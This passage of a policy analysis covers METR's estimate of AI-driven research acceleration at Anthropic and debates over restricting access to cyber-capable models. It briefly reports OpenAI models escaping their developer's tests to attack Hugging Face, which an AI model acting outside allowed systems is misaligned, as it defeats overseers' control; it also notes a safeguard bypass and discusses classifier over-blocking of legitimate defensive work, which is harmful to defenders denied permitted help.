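The plan would help officials catch mistakes, but the public would learn only that a review had taken place, because the centres' reports would be classified. Separately, FAS wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. The estimate matters because very fast progress could leave too little time to test each model and build safeguards.

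METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

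Readers can see some of the reasoning. On Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The published evidence alone is consistent with either a modest speed-up or a very large one.

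Most of the evidence that might narrow this down is missing. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, and the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

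Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety reason, since faster rivals would add to the danger. But a company protecting its lead would give the same reason, so an outsider can't separate the two motives.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. A second evaluator with the same access would provide another check if it wrote its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic could also promise to release the removed material in a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors. Even full publication might not settle the question, because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

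METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked the person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

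Access changed what the public knows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said that an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was literally accurate, but "roughly 2" would have informed readers better.

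The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The filing would probably have surprised anyone who had read only the August report.

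### The lattice-cryptography results

Later that month Anthropic published work by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it to resist future quantum computers. One of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic also supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

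Anthropic shared the results on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. It published them two weeks later, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day. Otto (2026) could therefore immediately tell readers of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that reviewers thought current data was safe. On December 3, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

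The early look mattered because the main result is easy to misread. When the number of structured pieces in the lattice is fixed, the attack's running time is roughly *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each piece. That time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected of any attack. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *n* = 256, so a reader applying the formula with base-2 logarithms would get 256^8, or 2^64 steps, which sounds feasible.

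But the formula leaves out large factors, including the effect of having several pieces. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far from feasible. Stronger versions of the standards also add pieces while keeping *n* at 256, whereas the new attack gains most as *n* grows. The panel still expects the attack to improve, and advised people to keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level they can support.

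An outsider can check a proof like this without having to trust Anthropic much. The whole argument is in the files, so it doesn't matter which model wrote it, how many attempts failed first or what the company hoped to find. METR's estimate depends on private figures, the choice of a comparison period and a guess about how fast research would have gone without AI, none of which Lean can check. Unlike a correct proof, a risk estimate can also go out of date when a better model or a new jailbreak appears.

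Some of the lattice work still needs human judgment. Somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper, and CIRG's cost estimate, for which the panel had help from AI models, has not been proved. Anthropic reported that it found no better attacks using ordinary computers, but as with any failed capability test, readers need to know how hard the model tried. The panel urged AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems held up and how much effort went into each.

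## Should defenders' access to dangerous capabilities be restricted?

After a sound assessment, officials still have to decide who may use a model. Because cyber capabilities are dual use, a restriction meant to stop criminals can also stop the people who repair the software criminals attack.

People's views on restricting access can't be reliably predicted from who employs them. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, then objected when the government restricted Fable 5 in June. OpenAI also vets the users of its strongest cyber tools, but wants many more people to have them. A week after Anthropic announced its small group of Mythos users, OpenAI offered a model tuned for defensive work to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

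Security researchers disagree among themselves too. More than 100 signed the June open letter against the export controls. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, also opposed the controls, but wrote on his blog that some signatories were playing down a danger they had earlier played up, SC Media reported.

### Arguments for restriction

If a new model lets both attackers and defenders find flaws ten times as fast, defenders have far more to fix, and an attacker needs only one usable flaw that they haven't fixed yet. But one flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a whole network. In AISI's simulated corporate network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, and a real security team might stop the attack by noticing any one of them. This protects a large bank more than a small firm where nobody is monitoring the network.

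Repairs are also slow. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), security teams often have to check that an update won't crash their systems, and many updates require downtime. Downtime is harder to arrange in a hospital or a power station than in an office. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says that developers shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

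However, a delay does little for a hospital whose software is still unpatched when the restriction ends. Such a hospital may gain more from measures that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

Supporters of restriction also point out that safeguards can fail. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos and potentially causing severe harm. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, which had similar capabilities and new safeguards, and Amazon's researchers soon bypassed those safeguards.

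The reply is that imperfect safeguards are enough if they make an attack through the model harder than an attack with the tools criminals already have. Stronger safeguards also hinder defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, much of it defensive.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest for open-weight models, whose release can create a persistent risk of misuse, according to AISI. A closed model can be switched off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in an evening, but switching it off doesn't delete the attack code people have already got from it.

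In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help some attackers, but still wants companies to release them. Saxe worries that most AI in democratic countries could otherwise come to run on Chinese models, which would issue commands on important servers. Which danger is greater depends on how likely a Chinese developer is to hide harmful behaviour in a model's files and how likely users are to find it, but Saxe doesn't estimate either likelihood.

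The last argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to prepare. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it argued that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread to developers less committed to safety, so defenders should use them first. AISI similarly describes the months before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. This argument supports a temporary restriction, and it fails if defenders don't use the time. Restriction also does little for defenders left off the access list, who, as HaystackID notes, face the same threats without the tool.

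### Arguments against restriction

The signatories of the June letter argued that restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get similar help elsewhere, citing GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7. OpenAI made a broader version of this argument when it wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay concentrated. But if the substitutes are that good, defenders can use them too and lose little when one model goes offline. Zack Korman, cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, told SC Media that the letter's statements "contradict each other". The signatories could answer that small differences between models matter to a defender checking millions of lines of code, but those differences would then matter to an attacker too.

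Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Saxe also points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the code, which they can check before release. The argument is convincing for a company like Google, which writes, checks and updates its own software. But a hospital can't rewrite the program that runs its scanners, and much of the internet depends on open-source projects with only a few volunteers, so having many defenders elsewhere may not help them.

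Saxe also doubts that criminals will rely much on closed models, because the developers watch for misuse and ban accounts, but can't monitor downloaded models. On this view, a public but monitored model helps defenders more than attackers. The Claude Code spying operation of 2025 is a counterexample, because the attackers chose a monitored service. But Anthropic caught them, which it couldn't have done if they had used an open-weight model on their own machines.

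Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. This is a good objection to a rule about how people use a tool they already have, but a weaker one to keeping a model on the developer's servers, because a criminal would still have to steal the model or get hold of a vetted account.

Finally, allies can lose protection. The June order shut out all foreign nationals, and American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first. Anthropic had been planning to add overseas organisations to Glasswing. Foreigners still benefit when an American company repairs software they also use, but they can't use the model to test their own networks. The restriction can harm Americans too, because many maintainers of the open-source software they depend on live abroad. Officials could avoid most of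 this harm by vetting users without regard to nationality.

### A race between attackers and defenders

A simple model helps to show which facts would settle the dispute. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any measurement.

If attackers find an undiscovered flaw at a constant rate *a*, and defenders find and fix it at a constant rate *d*, the probability that attackers find it before defenders fix it is *a*/(*a* + *d*). With *a* = 1 and *d* = 2, defenders are twice as likely as attackers to succeed on any given day, and attackers succeed first one time in three.

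| Situation | *a* | *d* | Attackers win the race | Attackers win at least one of ten races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new model | 1 | 2 | 33% | 98% |
| Public release, few defenders use it well | 3 | 4 | 43% | over 99% |
| Public release, many defenders use it well | 3 | 10 | 23% | 93% |
| Vetted defenders only | 1 | 6 | 14% | 79% |
| Vetted defenders only, but attackers have substitutes | 2.5 | 6 | 29% | 97% |

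Safety depends only on the ratio of the defenders' rate to the attackers' rate, so a public release makes people safer if it speeds up defenders by a larger factor than attackers. In the table, a release triples the attackers' rate, so it helps if the defenders' rate more than triples and does harm if it rises by less.

Restriction looks best in the table as long as attackers have no good substitute. If many defenders would use a release well, restriction is better only until substitutes raise *a* above 1.8. If few would, restriction remains better until *a* reaches 4.5, which is higher than the attackers' rate after a full release. People who agree about substitutes can therefore still disagree about restriction, because they differ on how many defenders would use a release well.

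The row with substitutes makes restriction look slightly worse than it should, because defenders outside the vetted group could use the substitutes too. If that raised *d* from 6 to 8, attackers would win 24% of races, about the same as after a well-used public release.

The last column supports the "one flaw" argument. Even under the most favourable policy, attackers probably win at least one race in ten. That may not be a disaster if the network has other defences, but an access policy alone is unlikely to keep attackers out.

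The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose substitutes arrive six months after a restricted model and raise *a* from 1 to 2.5, as in the table. If vetted defenders take two months on average to find and fix a flaw, most races end before the substitutes arrive, and attackers win about 15% of all races. If everyone works ten times more slowly, so that defenders take 20 months, attackers win about 25%. A six-month restriction is therefore worth much more for a web browser that updates itself than for a power station.

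The dispute turns mainly on these quantities:

- how soon attackers get a substitute, and how good it is
- how many attackers would use a monitored model
- how many more flaws defenders would fix if more of them had the model
- how long it takes to write a repair and install it

### How close the substitutes are

In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber ability. Epoch AI used a different measure from AISI's and a newer model, GLM-5.3, but the result fits AISI's earlier estimate of 4 to 7 months fairly well. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of four months in general ability, so open-weight models may be somewhat further behind in hacking than in other areas.

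Such estimates depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of various abilities, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. A restriction might therefore give defenders a few more months than the public scores suggest.

Some abilities can spread faster than the average. Kimi K3 first completed AISI's simulated corporate attack about three months after Mythos Preview did, though it succeeded less often.

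In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had turned 8 of 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser into working attack code. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The tests differed, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, but an open-weight model had roughly this ability less than five months after Anthropic's report.

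Open-weight models are also cheap. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Closed models can be substitutes too. AISI says GPT-5.5, which the June order did not cover, and Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. Anthropic also found that its public models could write exploits from published patches when their safeguards were turned off, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

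In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. The public evidence mostly contradicts him. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have tried harder the second time, but effort alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Schneier has a stronger case when he complains that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check its claims.

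### What attackers have done so far

Verizon's annual study of data breaches describes attacks just before the latest AI models. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). For the first time in the study's 19 years, software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way attackers gained access. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* puts their share at 31% of breaches.

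CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame this more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make it worse. All these breaches happened before Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they provide little evidence of what criminals could do with models that strong.

In 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it became public, and one in Marimo, a programming notebook, in under ten hours, according to Digital Today. Speed alone doesn't show that they used AI, because a skilled person can sometimes exploit a simple flaw in a day. There is more direct evidence in the Marimo case, where HaystackID reports that the security company Sysdig documented an AI agent at work after attackers had broken in through the flaw.

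Saxe thinks the danger has been exaggerated. Threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe attackers using AI to speed up familiar tasks, such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages. Criminals have been able to write such messages with AI for several years, and Saxe sees no revolution in their methods.

This is reasonable evidence that criminals adopt new tools slowly, but weaker evidence about what they would do with an unrestricted Mythos, because the strongest cyber models have been behind vetting or safeguards the whole time. Researchers also see only the attacks that someone detects.

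Criminals may not need the best models to do much of the harm. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that they can already gain a meaningful advantage from mid-tier ones. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to its models, but the conclusion fits the threat reports. If Baker is right, restricting the best models would not affect most current AI crime and would matter mainly for attacks that criminals can't yet carry out.

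Defenders have also used open-weight models against real attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called that overstated, and one incident isn't enough to show whether Delangue is right.

The Hugging Face breach also shows a limit of restricting public access, because the models escaped from their own developer's tests. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

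### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether defenders use a head start. Its most impressive numbers are counts of flaws found, but attackers can still find any flaw that a partner hasn't repaired. In October, Anthropic said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws found through the project and Anthropic's own scans were rated high or critical, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

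| Who looked for flaws | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | at least 129,000 verified | not given |
| Anthropic, in open-source software, to November 2 | 37,966 possible flaws, 6,009 confirmed | 629 |
| Mozilla, in Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Businesses using the public model Opus 4.7, in three weeks | not given | over 2,100 |

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic (2026), which publishes a running count for open-source software. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them. The people who maintain the software had received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had repaired 629 flaws, or 12%.

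That is better than in the spring, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Anyone who stole the details of those flaws would have a long list of targets without needing a capable model to find them.

Patrick Garrity counts only 217 repairs in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compared with Anthropic's 629. Garrity counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers 7,349 findings, while Anthropic's figure is a total for the whole programme. In the ledger, the number of fixes rose by only 15 between early September and early November, while the number of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws,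 and its chief executive signed the June letter, but anyone can repeat the count.

Some of the reports were also wrong or unimportant. Nearly two-thirds of those that maintainers received came directly from Anthropic without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. The 94% confirmation rate applies only to findings that security firms had reviewed.

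Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws with public identifiers that can be credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally mean that finding the flaws early allowed them to be fixed before anyone exploited them. Testing which explanation is right would require tracking similar flaws that defenders had not found first.

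However, the number of findings the ledger lists as duplicates is a warning about the head start. It rose from two in September to 1,670 by November. Some of the increase may only reflect that Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But if other people were finding the same flaws while maintainers worked through the backlog, attackers could have been finding them too. Finders have traditionally given companies up to 90 days to fix a flaw, partly on the assumption that nobody else has noticed it. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this assumption no longer holds.

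Mythos can be useful to defenders despite the low number of open-source repairs. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws because it had staff who knew the code and could ship an update. Businesses using Opus 4.7 fixed thousands within three weeks, and Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were repairing their own code. Serious flaws in open-source projects took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

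These numbers give some support to both sides. The businesses' results suggest that a wide release can raise the defenders' rate a lot, at least where the users own the code. But they got those results with a model that was already public, so they didn't need Mythos. In open-source projects, giving the model to more people would mostly add to a queue that maintainers already can't clear.

### From a repair to a protected computer

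A patch protects an organisation only once it is installed, and Verizon's data show that organisations were getting slower at installing patches even before the latest AI models. The median organisation took 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 the year before, according to Hive Security (2026). Organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited ones, down from 38%. The median organisation also faced about 50% more critical flaws than in the previous year, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

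Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. In Anthropic's tests on 21 Windows patches, Mythos Preview first triggered a flaw after 31 minutes and wrote eight complete exploits, the slowest in 5.7 hours. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch can therefore be exposed to a working exploit for six weeks. An open-weight model has already done similar work on Firefox, so restricting access to Mythos can't prevent this exposure for long.

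Adding a repair stage to the race shows how much this matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that attackers find a flaw at a rate of 1 per year, while defenders find it at a rate of 12 per year and then repair it and install the fix at a rate of 12 per year. Defenders have a 12/13 × 12/13 chance of finishing both stages before attackers succeed, so attackers win about 15% of races.

If a better model doubles the speed at which defenders find flaws, attackers win 11%. Even if defenders found every flaw instantly, attackers would win 8%, because repairs take time. If the extra reports create a backlog that halves the speed of repair, attackers win 18%, more than before the better model arrived.

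Faster repair would help under either access policy, and AI developers could do more to pay for it. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws. Someone still has to check the patches, and in many open-source projects that person is a volunteer.

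## Restricting by task, by user or by time

Developers and officials can restrict a model without banning it by blocking certain tasks for everyone, giving access only to certain users, or delaying its release. Anthropic and OpenAI now do all three at once. In June 2026 the US government also tried to restrict two models by nationality.

### By task

Anthropic trains Fable 5's safety classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. It published the categories in July, when it released its draft jailbreak scale.

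| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
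| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Some prohibited tasks are part of ordinary defence. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly practise hiding from antivirus software, for example to check that their own alarms work. It blocks requests for help with this anyway because it would help attackers far more than defenders.

Finding flaws falls into one of two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. This distinction follows the logic of uplift but is hard to apply, because a classifier often has to act before anyone knows how well hidden a flaw is. The boundary between the categories should also move whenever a competitor releases a better model.

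Because the classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic says the technique in the Amazon report only got past blocks inside the margin. That may be true, but outsiders can't see where the margin ends, so a developer could make the same claim about a more serious bypass.

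When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gets a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would block 990 harmful requests and miss 10. It would also block 19,980 harmless requests, so under 5% of the 20,970 blocked requests would be harmful.

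Most of the classifier's blocks are wrong because harmful requests are rare, not necessarily because the classifier is bad. If 1% of requests were harmful, a third of its blocks would be right.

It is more useful to compare the wider margin with a narrower one. Suppose a narrower margin would catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.5% of the rest. Widening it stops 40 more harmful requests and 14,985 more harmless ones, or about 375 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if the 40 would have been used to shut down hospitals, but not if they would have been used to find flaws that any scanner can find.

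The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If defenders send 50,000 of the million requests and all the wrongly blocked requests are theirs, they lose 40% of their requests, while the developer can truthfully report a false alarm rate of 2%. Developers should therefore publish a separate rate for security work.

Malware analysis may be a real case of over-blocking. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart as benign, but by October its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* warned users that the company's classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Either Anthropic had changed what it considered benign, or the classifiers were blocking work they should allow.

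A developer can also restrict tasks by building a product around a model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches. They presumably can't ask the model for an attack.

### By user

The main reason to check users is that, for high-risk tasks, the request alone doesn't show whether the work is legitimate. A hired tester and a criminal may both ask a model to break into the same server, but only the tester has the owner's permission.

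Anthropic started Project Glasswing with a small group in April 2026. The company's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 more organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each of these had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

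Anthropic picked organisations where an attack on their software would do the most damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 members, but a local hospital or a small security firm would never qualify. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools, so in June Glasswing reached at most about 0.1% of them.

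Outsiders can't check the selection either, because Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant for a wider group of security professionals and now has three tiers, which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* says that organisations with Enterprise or developer accounts can apply for any tier, while people on cheaper plans are eligible for one, Defense Access.

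OpenAI first presented its own programme as more open. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI's Fouad Matin said that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called Anthropic's gatekeeping of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026*. But OpenAI also vets users, and has since added more levels. OpenAI calls the programme Daybreak and described these levels in November:

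| Level | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | Reviewing and patching code, with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks and checking patches, with fewer refusals on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Break-in tests and exploit writing, with specialised cyber models |
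| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | The same work, with OpenAI's newest cyber model |

Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September. That is about ten times as many as Glasswing had in June.

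Blue and Red access differ greatly in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests in testing, such as building a chain of exploits. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue may help a lot with more routine work, but an independent researcher who writes exploits gains almost nothing from it and can't apply for Red.

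Members also give up some privacy. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Defenders' sessions can contain their methods and details of unrepaired flaws, and many members objected. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that Matin then said members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

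Vetting people does not stop models from breaking the rules on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Johnson writes that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident to teach it to stay within the systems its user had named.

### The August 2026 withdrawals

On August 19, nine days after OpenAI launched the Blue and Red tiers, users began reporting on its community forum that they had lost Blue access. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user said they had used it for a day, another for more than a month. Several said they had received no warning.

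OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again. One person failed the verification three times and could then no longer start the process. Another wrote that support staff had confirmed the fault was OpenAI's but said they could not restore the old approval or change the new result.

The thread attracted people with complaints, so we can't tell from it how many members had these problems. But OpenAI confirmed the basic story on its help page, writing that it had corrected a problem in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected accounts, and adding "This was our error". That wording suggests the original checks had wrongly approved some people, in which case some of the removals may have been justified. OpenAI also wrote there that applicants could not retry or appeal.

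By late November, OpenAI allowed another attempt in some cases. Support staff still could not overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

### By time

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people later. GPT-5.6's release roughly followed this pattern. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the model to government-approved partners. By August 10 the public could use GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards, Blue members could use it with fewer, and Red members could use GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI explained the tiers by what defenders needed and didn't mention the government's request, so it is unclear how much the request shaped them.

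OpenAI similarly restricted access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features. By late November, Red members could use Astra with fewer refusals, but Blue members were still waiting.

Delaying access to a model helps only while attackers lack a substitute. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and AISI's estimate for open-weight models was somewhat shorter. A three-month delay therefore gives defenders a real head start, but after a year the delay may mostly keep the model from people who obey the rules.

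The developer should say in advance what will end each stage. One good rule would be to end a stage when an open-weight model matches the restricted one on a particular test, or on a fixed date if none has by then. Otherwise a temporary restriction can easily become permanent, because nobody gets blamed when a hospital suffers an attack it could have prevented with access to the restricted model.

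### By nationality

The June order failed as a restriction by nationality because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Ordinary online services don't collect that information. An internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, and a payment card may show a billing country, but neither distinguishes an American in Ohio from a Canadian living there. Many people also use a model through another company's product, and the developer may never learn who they are.

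Identity checks went badly for OpenAI in August, even in a programme with thousands of members, and a developer that asked every user of a public model for a passport would have far more people to check. A spy could also get around the checks by borrowing or stealing an American's account.

Commerce soon moved from checking individuals to approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees, when it let Mythos 5 return. Approving organisations by country is also workable. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing a Financial Times report, lists Japan, France, India and South Korea among the countries in the Glasswing expansion.

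### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgments, and a badly run scheme could do worse on any of them.

| Restriction | Protection | Cost to small defenders | Fairness to allies | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By task | Good until someone finds a jailbreak | Moderate, from wrong blocks | Good, since the same rules apply everywhere | Easy, by adjusting the classifier |
| By user | Good if the checks work and members keep their accounts secure | High, since they often get access last | Depends on who gets in | Easy to remove a member, harder to undo a mistake |
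| By time | Good until attackers get a substitute | Low if short, high if it drags on | Good if allies get access at the same stage | Easy if there is an end date |
| By nationality | Weak, since attackers can use someone else's account | Very high in June, when everyone lost access | Poor | Easy on paper, but it took 18 days in June |

A reasonable combination is to let everyone use a model for low-risk tasks, vet users only for high-risk ones, and set a date for reviewing which tasks belong in each group. Small defenders would then need to apply for access only for work such as break-in tests. It would also limit the damage from a mistake like OpenAI's in August, because someone who lost special access could still review and patch code.

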